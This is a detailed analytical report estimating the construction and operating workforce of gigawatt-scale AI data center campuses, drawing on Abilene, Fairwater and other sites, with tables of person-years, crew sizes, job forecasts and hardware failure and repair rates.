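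The fast schedule at Abilene must have added labor hours, because trades that would normally follow one another get in each other's way and have to redo work when they share a building. Thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two buildings, which opened 12 months after the steel started to go up, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. It was the fastest build Cleanview had measured. On the other hand, Rosendin had a subsidiary make 60% of the electrical infrastructure in a factory, and its president told ACP that equipment was often on site before the electricians were ready for it. Both should have saved hours, so a campus with its electrical systems built on site might have needed even more labor than Abilene did.

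Unfinished work makes the gap larger. Only about 300 MW of facility power was running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November. A state filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), lists a completion date of December 21, 2026 for one of them. By November, Epoch AI listed the whole campus as operational. Oracle's total dates from June, so it excludes several months of fitting-out and testing. If 10% to 20% of the work remained, which is a guess, the final total would be 22 to 25 million hours.

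Adding the missing work and subtracting the gas plant gives 14,800 to 18,400 hours per MW, or 7 to 9 person-years. YazdanPanah's figure of 8.3 is within that range, and CSIS's figure of 5 is well below it. Abilene is only one site, and an unusually rushed one, but CSIS's figure looks much too low for a modern AI campus. A planner who used it would expect the reference campus to take 5,000 person-years, when it might take 8,000.

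### Travelling crews, long weeks and camps

Abilene could not have supplied this workforce from its own population. ACP reports that Rosendin's craft workers in West Texas come from 37 states, and Crusoe acknowledges that it had to bring in specialists from across the country, although it prefers to hire locally. In Indiana, the union IUOE Local 841 says that outside crews are shutting out local workers. Contract terms under discussion there included delay penalties of $175,000 to $1 million a day. Penalties that large give a contractor good reason to fly in an experienced crew and pay for long workweeks.

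Some developers house the crews themselves. In Dickens County, Texas, a company that has built lodgings for oil workers is putting up a camp for over 1,000 people beside a planned 1.6-gigawatt data center, according to Gizmodo's *Coming Soon, From the People Behind ICE Detention Camps*. At Abilene's ratio of workers to megawatts, the site would have about 7,500 workers at its peak, so most would have to live elsewhere.

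Construction workers often rent their housing. Searchlight New Mexico interviewed a 20-year-old from Arizona at the site of Project Jupiter, the Stargate campus in New Mexico. He had moved into an apartment complex across the state line in El Paso and said it was full of construction workers.

These arrangements affect the cumulative headcount in opposite directions. Long weeks reduce it, and a camp may too, if people stay longer because they don't have to find a room or commute an hour each way. But travelling workers increase it, because they tend to leave when their part of the job is done and a different crew arrives for the next phase. A local electrician could stay in the area and work on a later building, while one whose family lives in another state has less reason to wait.

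Night shifts complicate daily headcounts. In October 2024 the contractor Kiewit added a shift from 7 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. at Fairwater, according to a construction update from Microsoft. A company's "daily" workforce figure may include both shifts, while a count of cars at noon would include only the day shift.

Adding up all the contractors' payrolls would overcount workers, because people change employers without leaving the site. During the Fairwater job, Gurtz moved more than 90 craft workers from a smaller local firm onto its own payroll, according to Mandala. People also move between sites, so adding the cumulative headcounts of two campuses would count some of them twice. Rosendin expects to employ over 4,000 craft workers across its West Texas projects, and some of them will probably go from Abilene to the Crusoe campus near Amarillo.

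### A range for the reference campus

The best evidence for peak headcount is the ratio of workers to megawatts at real sites. Abilene had about 5 workers per MW of facility power on an ordinary busy day, or 7.5 if Oracle's figure of 9,000 workers was a peak. Fairwater had nearly 7, although some of its 3,000 workers may have been working on the second building. The forecasts for Hyperion's original plan and for Pecos are lower, at 2.5 to 3, as expected for larger campuses that take longer to build.

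There are only two records of cumulative headcount, 8,000 at Abilene and 10,000 at Fairwater. Scaled to 1,000 MW, Abilene's figure is about 6,700, which is a minimum. Fairwater's is about 22,600, which is probably too high for a campus where crews move from one building to the next.

| Reference campus, 1,000 MW, data center only | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years of work on site | 6,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
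| Peak headcount | 2,500 | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| Cumulative headcount | 7,000 | 12,000 | 23,000 |

The best guesses are consistent with one another. At 55 to 60 hours a week, about 5,600 people working for a full calendar year would complete 8,000 person-years of work. If 12,000 people shared that work, they would stay a little under six months on average. That is within the three to seven months at Fairwater and below the nine or ten at Abilene, if Abilene's cumulative total was 8,000 workers.

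The amount of work is the most certain of the three quantities, though the estimate relies largely on one site. Peak headcount depends on the schedule, so a developer willing to take five years could stay near the low end. Cumulative headcount is the least certain, because nobody has published how long the average worker stays. Error in the power figures alone could put Fairwater's scaled total anywhere from 16,000 to 32,000, because Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

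A campus that generates all its own electricity from gas would need another 3,800 to 6,000 person-years of construction work at the rates that EPA and CSIS use. Some electricians and pipefitters could work on both the data center and the power plant, so the number of workers would probably grow by less than the amount of work.

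## Electrical, cooling and network crews

Two contractors expected to employ about half of the Abilene workforce at its peak. ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, a trade-magazine profile from summer 2025, gives an expected total of nearly 5,000 people. Rosendin, the electrical contractor, thought it might need 1,600 of them, and Southland, the mechanical contractor, more than 900. Most of the rest would work for the general contractor, DPR, or one of its 60 subcontractors, on foundations, steel, wall panels, drywall and doors. Few projects publish a breakdown like this, so the estimates for the reference campus rely heavily on Abilene.

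The crews that build the shell spend much less time on each building than the electrical and mechanical crews. DPR's team hung 672 factory-made wall panels on each of the first two buildings, at 15 to 20 a day, and enclosed each building in under eight weeks. Every building has four computer halls, and each hall takes about ten months from the start of work until the power is on. DPR staggers the electrical and mechanical crews, so the crew that finishes hall A moves to hall C, and the crew from hall B moves to hall D. When the campus grew from two buildings to eight, the same crews could repeat this sequence in the new buildings.

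### Electrical crews, from the substation to the racks

Electricians arrive before the building goes up, because the main cables run underground. They lay conduit, the pipe that protects the cables, in trenches between the substation and the halls. Rosendin uses only two designs for the frames that hold the buried conduit, so a crew that has installed a few can install the rest quickly.

Abilene began with a 200 MW substation. A second, 1,000 MW substation takes power at 345,000 volts through five main transformers, according to *Stargate*, an account of the site by the investment research firm CitriniResearch, based partly on drone footage. Transformers for AI sites can weigh hundreds of tons, according to CSIS, so crane operators have to set them in place before anyone can connect them. High-voltage work is a separate specialty, and some of these workers may work for the utility's contractors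 and not appear in Rosendin's headcount. *A 21st Century Goldrush Inside the Race to Store the World's Data*, from IBEW, the main US electricians' union, describes a New Mexico campus where one local had nearly 450 members on site and also supplied the crews for three new high-voltage lines.

Closer to the halls, electricians install smaller transformers and switchgear, the cabinets of circuit breakers and switches that route power and cut off a faulty section. They also wire the batteries, the generators and the switches that transfer the load to them when the main supply fails. The amount of this work varies a lot with the design. Abilene has ten gas turbines and only 18 small diesel generators, according to CitriniResearch, while the plans for one Project Rainier data center include 238 generators.

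Inside a hall, power travels along busways, which are enclosed copper bars above the rows of racks. Each rack connects to a busway through a plug-in box, so the busways have to be ready before the computers arrive. Many data centers have two complete power paths in case one fails, which doubles the equipment to install. Abilene's electrical design is fairly lean. Rosendin's superintendent told ENR that his team left out the spare circuits that customers often request but never use. A more cautious owner might need more electricians per megawatt.

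In late July 2025, Rosendin had more than 1,200 of the 2,785 people on site, or 43%. Its later peak of 1,800 was about 32% of Crusoe's highest daily count. Not all of Rosendin's workers are electricians. When it recruited 700 people for Abilene and several other Texas projects, it also sought general laborers and support staff, according to Texas Contractor's *Rosendin Amps Up Workforce With 700 New Jobs in Central Texas*. DPR tried to keep the low-voltage electrical work, which usually includes alarms, security systems and data cabling, for its own employees. Rosendin's headcount is still probably a fair guide to the number of electrical workers, because it includes some people who don't do electrical work but leaves out any DPR employees who do.

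Evidence from other sites is less precise. IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* raises the question of how a union local with 500 members could find "1,000 or 2,000 electricians" for Meta's Hyperion campus. That would be 20% to 40% of the 5,000 construction jobs Meta had announced, but the local's manager said nobody knew the real number. Older data centers needed far fewer electricians. Around 2021, the union's local in Columbus, Ohio, had 100 to 300 members on each of several projects, working 50 to 60 hours a week and sometimes in two shifts. A Rosendin executive said the company had finished a 32 MW data center in six months by running three shifts at the peak.

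The Abilene headcounts also give a rough estimate of electricians' hours per megawatt. If Rosendin's share of the hours matched its share of the people, 32% to 43%, its crews worked 6.4 to 8.6 million of the 20 million hours Oracle reports. That is 5,300 to 7,200 hours per MW, three to four times the 1,800 CSIS assumes. This estimate may be too high, since electricians make up a smaller share of the workforce in the early months. But the first two buildings had taken 2.75 million hours by May 2025, before they were finished. If electrical crews worked 43% of those hours, they had put in about 3,900 hours per MW, more than twice the CSIS figure.

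Some of these people came from Abilene's small electrical firms. One owner told The Texas Tribune that he had lost five workers to the data centers, which paid $35 an hour plus overtime and living expenses, while he could afford $20. A homebuilder's electrician lost two lead workers and several helpers. Rosendin's peak crew at one site equals 2.5% of Texas's roughly 71,000 electricians, although the company hired many of its people elsewhere.

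### Half the budget, a sixth of the hours

IBEW says that 45% to 70% of the cost of building a data center goes to the electrical subcontractor. In the CSIS model, electricians work about a sixth of the hours. If both are right, electrical contractors' share of the cost is three or four times their electricians' share of the hours.

The union's range comes from its interviews around 2021 with Paul Mella, who ran the large electrical contractor Dynalectric D.C., and Ron Rockwood, then president of the developer Sabey Data Centers. They offered it as an estimate that varies with the design, and the union's article gives no breakdown. IBEW repeated the range in 2025 without naming them, and the Texas Tribune repeated it in 2026 as a share of "the entire budget for data center construction". All three articles therefore rest on one estimate that is about five years old. The estimate can't include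 the computers, because they account for most of the cost of an AI campus.

An electrical contractor's price includes labor and any transformers, switchgear, batteries and cable that the contractor buys for the job. This equipment could explain the gap if enough of the contract is left after paying the electricians. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a conventional AI hall costs $14.6 million per MW, so 45% to 70% of that would be $6.6 to $10.2 million per MW. Suppose an electrician's time costs the contractor $100 an hour, nearly three times the Abilene wage, to allow for overtime, lodging, benefits and supervision.

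| Electrician-hours per MW | Labor cost per MW | Share of the electrical contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 (CSIS) | $0.18 million | 2–3% |
| 5,300 (Abilene, low) | $0.53 million | 5–8% |
| 7,200 (Abilene, high) | $0.72 million | 7–11% |

Even in the last row, about nine-tenths of the money pays for something other than electricians' time. Most of it presumably buys equipment and materials, and the rest covers design, factory work, overhead and profit. The assumed $100 could be wrong by a factor of two without changing this result. Equipment spending can therefore easily explain the gap, and the budget share is almost useless for estimating how many electricians a site needs.

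The electrical subcontractor's share of the budget also depends on who buys the equipment. At Abilene, Crusoe bought some of the electrical equipment itself, according to Associated Construction Publications (ACP), so the electrical contract doesn't include the price of that equipment. A developer that bought all the large items directly could reduce the subcontractor's share to well below 45%, even though the electricians did the same work.

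The two figures are compatible, but the CSIS share still looks too low. Rosendin's headcounts and Bontigui and colleagues' estimate both suggest a share of 30–40% of the hours. CSIS also used the table for an industry in which BLS counted fewer than 12,000 electricians in 2019, compared with about 496,000 at "building equipment contractors", the category that includes electrical subcontractors.

### Pipefitters and the other cooling trades

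Some of the people who build the cooling system also arrive early. Oracle's *The work came home* (2026) profiles a pipefitter who leads a crew at Project Jupiter in New Mexico. He had been there for seven months by September 2026, and much of the site was still dirt when he started. His crew works from 6:00 a.m. to 4:30 p.m. six days a week, or 63 hours including breaks.

Crane crews lower the heavy pumps, heat exchangers, chillers and fans into position, and millwrights, who specialize in machinery, level and align them. Pipefitters cut and hang the connecting pipe, and welders join the sections. Insulation workers then wrap the cold pipes so that water does not condense on them. At Fairwater, hot water from the halls flows to rows of cooling fins along the sides of the complex, where 172 twenty-foot fans cool it before it returns to the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's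 most powerful AI data center* reports that, according to Microsoft, the site has the world's second-largest water-cooled chiller plant.

Liquid-cooled data centers still need the older trades. Microsoft says more than 90% of Fairwater uses a closed liquid loop and the rest uses outside air, so sheet-metal workers have air-handling equipment to install there, though much less than in an ordinary data center.

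Before the loop goes into service, crews flush the pipes with water, since dirt or bits of weld could block the narrow channels in the metal plates on the chips. Flushing the pipes at a large site takes a lot of water. Southland designed a system for Abilene that purifies the water by reverse osmosis, which forces it through a fine membrane, and expected the system to reduce the water needed for flushing by 75%. At Fairwater, crews filled the loop during construction, and the same liquid now circulates continuously.

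Controls technicians start near the end of construction. They connect sensors, valves and pumps to the software that runs the cooling system. They have to get the timing right because, according to CSIS, the heat from an AI hall can jump within seconds when a training job starts, whereas an office building warms up slowly and predictably. Unlike a welder working on one pipe, these technicians need to know how the whole cooling system is meant to behave.

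Southland forecast more than 900 people at Abilene, about 18% of the expected peak. Scaled by power, that comes to 750 or more for the reference campus. The number of cooling workers may be higher, because 30 smaller subcontractors worked under Rosendin and Southland, and ENR does not specify whether the forecast includes them. Southland planned on about 200 field supervisors, more than the 180 that Rosendin had assigned to a much larger crew. The article doesn't explain the difference, but the two firms may define a supervisor differently.

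A large site would probably have to bring in insulation workers because they are scarce. In YazdanPanah's labor model, a typical Midwestern region had enough candidates to meet average staffing needs in most trades, but not enough mechanical insulation workers or structural ironworkers. At peak staffing, the supply of pipefitters, sheet-metal workers and millwrights was also tight.

### Racks, fiber and the people who connect them

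AI halls contain so much fiber mainly because of the network that joins the chips. In McKinsey's *The AI infrastructure of the future*, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, describes it as a "high-performance backend network" through which one GPU can send data straight to another.

Cable crews can begin once the halls are dry and the overhead trays are up. They pull fiber along the trays and between buildings. Splicers join the longest cables by melting the ends of the glass fibers together. After the racks arrive, technicians plug in the remaining cables, clean and label the ends, and test each connection.

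The rack crews have a short but delicate job. They roll each rack from the loading dock to its position, bolt it down, connect it to the busway and the coolant hoses, and check for leaks. Each hall at Abilene has room for 500 racks and can power up to 25 MW of computing equipment. Five hundred of Nvidia's AI racks would draw at least 50 MW, so there is only enough power to fill at most half the positions with them. The other positions presumably hold network switches, storage and ordinary servers, or stay empty.

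At Abilene's ratio of 20 rack positions per MW of IT power, the reference campus would have 14,000 to 17,000, of which about 5,000 would hold GPUs. If placing and connecting a rack takes 20 to 40 worker-hours, which is a guess, filling every position would take 140 to 320 person-years.

Fiber lengths are harder to convert into labor estimates because companies measure them in different ways. Microsoft says that Fairwater has enough fiber cable to circle the Earth four times, and Tom's Hardware puts it at 4.5 times, which gives a range of 100,000 to 112,000 miles. Industrial Info reports that a Corning executive gave a far larger figure, 8 million miles, for Meta's Louisiana campus. The planned campus is much bigger, with 5,000 MW of IT power according to Louisiana Economic Development, but it would still have 1,600 miles of fiber per MW, compared with about 300 at Fairwater if Fairwater's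 figure covers only the first building. The most likely explanation is that Corning, which makes the glass, counts every fiber separately. A single cable can contain hundreds of fibers, and a worker pulls them all at once.

Even the Fairwater figure implies 5.3 to 5.9 million hours of work if it measures separate cables and one worker can install 100 feet an hour. That is almost half of the 12.1 million hours Microsoft forecast for building its new Wisconsin data centers, an implausibly large share for cabling. Either the crews pull many cables together, or Microsoft also counts individual fibers.

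Counting connections is a better way to estimate cabling labor. The reference campus would have 350,000 to 400,000 chips. In a network with three layers of switches, each chip needs one cable to reach the first layer and a share of the cables between layers, or roughly three cables in all, so the campus would need 1.1 to 1.2 million cables. If each takes half a worker-hour to route, plug in and test, the total is 530,000 to 600,000 hours, or 250 to 290 person-years. The half-hour is not based on a published labor rate, and halving or doubling it gives a range of about 130 to 580 person-years.

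Adding the racks brings the total to between 270 and 900 person-years, or 3% to 11% of the on-site labor for the campus. A crew of 130 to 440 people working 55 hours a week could do this in 18 months. The group is small, though it installs the most expensive equipment on the site. The tenant or an equipment supplier may employ these people directly, so a count of construction workers could miss them.

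### Commissioning teams

Commissioning brings in independent test agents, who check the contractors' work for the owner, and the equipment makers' field engineers, who start up and adjust their own companies' products. Electricians and pipefitters stay on to operate switches and valves and to fix whatever fails. A photograph in IBEW's 2025 article shows an electrician and an outside representative looking for hot spots on a large transformer during commissioning.

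The teams test a hall before its computers are running by bringing in load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the racks will. In the final test, they cut the main supply while everything is running to see whether the batteries, generators and cooling respond together. Fairwater started up in April 2026, and Microsoft announced in late June that it was complete and fully operational.

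Published accounts rarely give the size of commissioning teams. ENR's profile of Abilene includes the number of supervisors and subcontractors but not test agents, so a rough estimate has to start from the number of buildings. The reference campus would need about seven buildings as large as Abilene's. If 30 to 60 test agents and factory specialists spend six months at each building, the campus needs about 100 to 200 person-years of commissioning. With two or three buildings in testing at once, 60 to 180 of these people would be on site.

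Commissioning staff are few, but they work on every system in the building. Those who run the final test learn how much power the building can draw and how much heat its cooling system can remove, which an electrician wiring one hall may never learn.

### Work that moves to factories

Rosendin needed fewer workers at Abilene because its subsidiary, Modular Power Solutions, supplied 60% of the electrical infrastructure as factory-built units, an arrangement Rosendin's president described to ACP as "plug and play".

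Other contractors do the same thing on a smaller scale. Around 2021, Dynalectric was using computer models to bend most of its conduit off site. DPR ordered its wall panels in only four types, and a factory made them in under 40 days. CitriniResearch mentions Powell Industries, which sells complete buildings with the switchgear already inside. Some of the computer wiring is also done off site. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*, each Nvidia rack connects its GPUs so closely that they can work as a single processor. The people who assemble the rack make those connections, so the site crew only has to connect the rack to everything else.

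There are even fewer public figures for factories than for sites. One electrical shop in Frederick, Maryland, has 100,000 square feet of floor space and employs 120 members of the local electricians' union, according to IBEW. Power Solutions built it to supply data center projects across the river in Virginia.

Factory work for the reference campus might employ roughly 450 to 900 people for two years, the staff of four to eight shops the size of the one in Frederick. This assumes that factories take over half as much of the campus's work as Bontigui and colleagues consider possible, which seems reasonable for a project like Abilene. Construction crews would then avoid 3.75 million hours, or 1,800 person-years. Factories might need only half as many hours to do the same work, and at most the full amount, which gives 900 to 1,800 person-years of factory labor.

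Prefabrication also puts more of the work in design offices, because a factory needs finished drawings before it can start. In March 2024, about 25 people, including architects, engineers and contractors, met at Crusoe's San Francisco office to plan Abilene. Later, when the team had to swap some equipment, 84 office employees helped with the changes and cut a possible delay from 154 days to 28. A count of workers on site would not include any of these people.

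### Crew sizes for the reference campus

The table divides the best guesses for the whole campus (a peak of 5,000 people and 8,000 person-years) among the trades. A "documented" figure is a contractor's own number for Abilene, scaled by power. A "modeled" figure is the total multiplied by a share from a labor model. An "inferred" figure depends on an assumption that no source confirms, such as how long it takes to connect a cable.

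Electrical work gets 30% to 40% of the hours, based on Bontigui and colleagues. Cooling gets 15% to 20%, based on Southland's share of the expected headcount at Abilene. The "everything else" row is the remainder after subtracting the other crews, and it would be larger if the trades peaked at different times.

The number of different people who work in each trade depends on its turnover, which probably varies. If turnover were the same in every trade, the 12,000 people who might work at the reference campus would include 3,600 to 4,800 electrical workers and 1,800 to 2,400 workers in the cooling trades.

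| Crew | On site at the busiest time | Person-years | When it is on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 1,500 (documented) | 2,400–3,200 (modeled) | From the first trenches to final testing |
| Cooling | 750 or more (documented, a forecast) | 1,200–1,600 (inferred) | From early pipework to final testing |
| Racks and network | 130–440 (inferred) | 270–900 (inferred) | Late in each building |
| Commissioning | 60–180 (inferred) | 100–200 (inferred) | Last months of each building |
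| Everything else | 2,100–2,600 (inferred) | 2,100–4,000 (inferred) | Mostly early in each building |
| Factory-built modules, off site | 450–900 in factories (inferred) | 900–1,800 (inferred), not part of the 8,000 | Never, except to deliver or repair units |

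## Staff who run the site and the vendor engineers who service it

Running an AI campus probably takes about a tenth as many people as work on site at the peak of construction. Companies rarely publish staffing figures for individual campuses, though. Public figures for Abilene range from 57 to 2,350 permanent jobs, and all are contract minimums or forecasts.

### Job guarantees, forecasts and payrolls

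The figure of 57 jobs dates from December 2021, before Abilene was an AI project. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) describes a $2.4 billion campus for Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive computing. City documents that Bloomberg saw in January 2025, after the plan had changed, still require at least 57 full-time positions with an average wage of $57,600. That requirement is a legal minimum and doesn't estimate how many staff eight buildings of AI chips would need.

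The job forecasts rose with the number of buildings. The Texas Economic Development Council (2024) published a projection of 100 jobs for the two-building first phase. When the plan grew to eight buildings, the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) raised the forecast to 400. Both figures equal 50 jobs per building, which the corporation presents as a minimum. Its *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an entry for an economic development award, describes the corporation's targets as deliberately conservative. Some reports give 357 jobs on completion, which may be a revised minimum, since it equals the guaranteed 57 plus 50 for each of the six later buildings.

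The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) gives the highest forecast, about 2,350 permanent jobs. The forecast covers the same eight buildings but also includes jobs in supplying their power and jobs that depend on local spending, much as the construction impact studies do.

Job guarantees reveal little about actual staffing. A 2026 tax agreement between Haskell County, Texas, and a Crusoe project company requires 50 full-time jobs, however many data centers the company builds. Contractors' employees count toward the 50, but the definition does not mention a tenant's employees. If the company falls short, it can avoid a breach by making a larger annual payment to the county. The increase is proportional to the shortfall and is at least $200,000 for each missing job. The company can use this option for no more than two years in a row.

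Microsoft publishes figures closer to a payroll count. The 325 employees in Texas that Bloomberg cited in January 2025 came from a company report of April 2024, which also forecast 791 employees and contractors by the end of 2026. In October 2025, Microsoft put the number at about 530 for its data centers around San Antonio. Microsoft (2026) gives 635 direct jobs there in 2025, plus 1,600 "on-site contractors and additional jobs supported". The 1,600 figure is nearly useless for a headcount because it may combine on-site workers, such as security guards, with restaurant staff in town.

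The US Chamber of Commerce's figure of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical data center is an estimate based on spending, not a headcount. Goldman and Rapp repeated it in January 2026, with technicians, facilities staff and security as examples. It comes from the Chamber's May 2017 study, *Data Centers*, which applied federal job multipliers to the spending of a data center of about 165,000 square feet that costs $18.5 million a year to run. The result was 157 jobs. About 40 of them come from the electricity bill, and the others include jobs at suppliers and in local shops. The study budgets only $2.8 million a year for staffing, which would pay for 56 people at its average wage of about $50,000, and fewer if data center staff earn more than that.

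Other estimates also come to about 50 people per building. Industry representatives told JLARC that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contract workers. The George Mason University brief repeats JLARC's figure. Microsoft says that each of its buildings in Texas typically supports around 50 employees. Abilene's buildings are about twice as large as JLARC's typical one and use much more power per square foot, so staffing levels per building based on older data centers may be too low for them.

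Companies' forecasts for other large campuses vary widely. Skinner reports that Meta expects more than 300 employees in El Paso and that Microsoft expects "hundreds" of operating jobs at its 2-gigawatt project in Pecos. Amazon forecasts 750 full-time jobs in northwest Louisiana, where it now plans three campuses, and 2,000 across all its data centers in Mississippi.

| Jobs | Where | What the number is | Does it include contractors? |
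|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | Abilene | Legal minimum, from 2021 | Unclear |
| 100 | Abilene, two buildings | Forecast | Unclear |
| 400 | Abilene, eight buildings | Forecast, presented as a minimum | Unclear |
| 2,350 | Abilene, eight buildings | Forecast with multiplier effects | Yes, with many off-site jobs |
| 50 | Haskell County, any number of buildings | Legal minimum | Yes |
| 325 | Microsoft, all of Texas, April 2024 | Company headcount | Apparently not |
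| 635 | Microsoft, San Antonio area, 2025 | Company headcount | No |
| 157 | "Typical" US data center, 2017 | Model output | Yes, with many off-site jobs |
| Over 300 | Meta, El Paso | Forecast | Unclear |
| 750 | Amazon, northwest Louisiana | Forecast | Unclear |

### What the staff do, and who employs them

Facility technicians maintain the switchgear, generators, batteries, pumps and chillers. Hardware technicians replace failed servers, drives and other computer parts. Network staff look after the switches and fiber. Controls operators monitor the power and cooling systems and respond to alarms. Guards staff the gates and patrol the site. A campus with its own generation also needs power-plant operators. Crusoe told Bloomberg that turbine operators would be among the permanent staff at Abilene. The rest are managers, safety officers, storekeepers and cleaners.

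A count of the owner's employees leaves out many of the people who work at the site. Microsoft's list of operating jobs in Texas includes "security contractors", so its guards work for another company. Outside firms also do much of the industry's cleaning and building maintenance. When one company owns the building and another owns the computers, as at Abilene, the hardware technicians may work for the tenant or its contractor. If half the workers are contractors, as JLARC heard, a company that reports 300 employees has about 600 people on site over a week.

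### The minimum crew

A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each person is away for six weeks a year on vacation, sick leave or training, it takes about 4.7. Longer shifts don't change these numbers unless people also work more hours per week.

Even a small site therefore needs dozens of people. It might have two facility technicians on duty at all times, because nobody should work alone on high-voltage equipment, plus one hardware technician, one controls operator and two guards. Filling those six posts around the clock requires 28 people, not counting managers and anyone who works only during the day. Microsoft's 50 employees per building work in shifts around the clock, so at most about 11 would be in the building at once.

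Several buildings on a large campus can share gate guards and control-room staff, so these teams grow more slowly than the site's power capacity, but repair work grows with the number of chips.

### How often the hardware fails

The best-known failure figures come from the training of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. The job ran on about 16,000 GPUs. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating such failures, recounts that failures stopped the job 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day, and that hardware caused 78% of them.

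Meta has since published data from a newer job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. That is about half the Llama 3 rate, assuming eight GPUs per server, the usual number for chips of that generation. Hardware again caused 78% of the interruptions. The GPUs' memory was the largest single cause, at 23%, followed by devices on the server's internal data connections, at 18%. Faulty GPU computation, once the top cause, fell to 7%, partly because Meta became quicker to isolate malfunctioning GPUs.

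The same paper reports a failure every 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. Scaled to that size, the smaller job's rate would mean one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues describe the 18-minute figure as both an estimate and production data, without explaining the discrepancy. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate in between, roughly 30 minutes.

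The table scales these rates to the reference campus's 350,000 to 400,000 chips. Converge Digest gives a slightly lower density for Abilene, with up to 50,000 chips per building, or about 330,000 per 1,000 MW.

| Evidence | Published rate | Events per day at the reference campus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, in *AIReSim* | 466 in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs | 190–220 interruptions |
| Salpekar and colleagues, smaller job | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 100–115 interruptions |
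| *From Detection to Recovery* | One every 30 minutes on 100,000 GPUs | 170–190 interruptions |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger job | One every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs | 280–320 interruptions |

These rates all come from chips older than those the reference campus would use. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100, according to a study cited in *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, so more powerful chips may fail more often. But newer GPUs are also better at containing errors, so an error can stop a program without disabling the chip.

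Published network failure rates differ even more. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, repeats a common illustration that assumes each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average, so a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail within half an hour. At that rate, 190 to 220 links would fail every day at the reference campus. In production at Alibaba, only 0.057% of such links failed per month, according to figures in *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), which would mean about seven failures a day at the campus. Applying Alibaba's rate to all 1.1 to 1.2 million cables in the campus network gives about 20 a day, which is probably a better basis for staffing.

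### From failures to repairs

Many interruptions need no repair. *Leto* reports that restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. The remaining failures needed at least a reset, and often a repair or a new part. If 27% to 77% of interruptions led to a physical repair, the reference campus would have about 30 to 250 repairs a day.

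The upper figure is probably too high, because a reset fixes some of the remaining cases and one bad machine can interrupt a job repeatedly. In Meta's data, only seven servers accounted for 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting a fault. But the interruption counts miss repairs to idle machines and to parts with a working backup, such as one of two power supplies.

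IBM's hardware failure rates provide a rough check. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running after hardware failures, reports rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters. If those are percentages of servers and each server has eight GPUs, the reference campus would have 30 to 80 failures a day. Adding 20 cable faults and an allowance for smaller parts gives a best guess of around 100 physical repairs a day.

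Figures for the labor per repair are harder to find. A technician has to locate the machine, fetch the part, disconnect the power and coolant, make the swap, test the result and send the old part back. If that takes three worker-hours, which is a guess, 100 repairs a day would require about 60 hardware technicians. The campus would need about 12 for 30 two-hour repairs a day, and about 200 for 250 four-hour repairs a day.

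Technicians don't always have to repair failed hardware immediately. Meta keeps spare GPUs on standby, and software can replace a failed GPU with a spare within minutes. Salpekar and colleagues also describe a method that divides the GPUs into large groups and restarts only the group with the failure while the others continue training. On about 98,000 GPUs, this method cut the time lost per failure from 10 minutes to 3. A broken server can then wait for the day shift, so the owner can keep fewer technicians on duty at night.

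### When the vendor's engineers come

Site technicians usually make simple swaps themselves, replacing a whole server, drive or cable with a spare and sending the faulty part to its maker. The vendor's field engineers are more likely to come when a fault returns after a swap, when it is in the rack's wiring or cooling, or when the warranty reserves the work for them. IBM found that many of its hardware failures required vendor repair.

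If vendor engineers did a fifth of the repair hours at the reference campus, that would be full-time work for about 12 people. The makers of generators, batteries, switchgear and chillers also send engineers for scheduled maintenance and for faults that the site's own technicians can't fix. If this takes about as much labor as the vendor repairs, the campus would have the equivalent of 25 full-time vendor engineers.

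More people than that would visit, because many vendors send whoever is available in the region. It seems plausible that 100 to 300 different vendor engineers would visit a campus with seven large buildings each year, but no operator has published a visitor count that could confirm this. Some return to the same site for years, while others come only once, for example to replace a pump.

### Remote staff, automation and robots

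The people who run the computing jobs don't need to be at the site. At Meta, software collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and looks for the machine that is holding up the others. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it found the right server 97.8% of the time. Other software removes faulty servers from a job automatically. Engineers still investigate the difficult cases. Finding the seven servers that caused Meta's numerical errors took several hours to several days per case.

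Some problems, such as network congestion, involve no broken part. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. A remote engineer can reroute traffic or restart a job, but a site technician can do little. The remote group also includes the researchers whose models are in training, and a count of on-site staff leaves out everyone in this group.

Automation has so far changed diagnosis more than physical work. *Global Data Center Survey 2025*, by Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, found that most operators would let AI analyze sensor data or predict when equipment needs maintenance, but most would not let it control equipment, change settings or manage staff. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that operators' expectations of AI had declined slightly. More than half of operators had difficulty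 finding qualified candidates, so they have a strong reason to automate what they can. Both surveys cover data centers of all kinds, and the newest AI campuses may be more automated.

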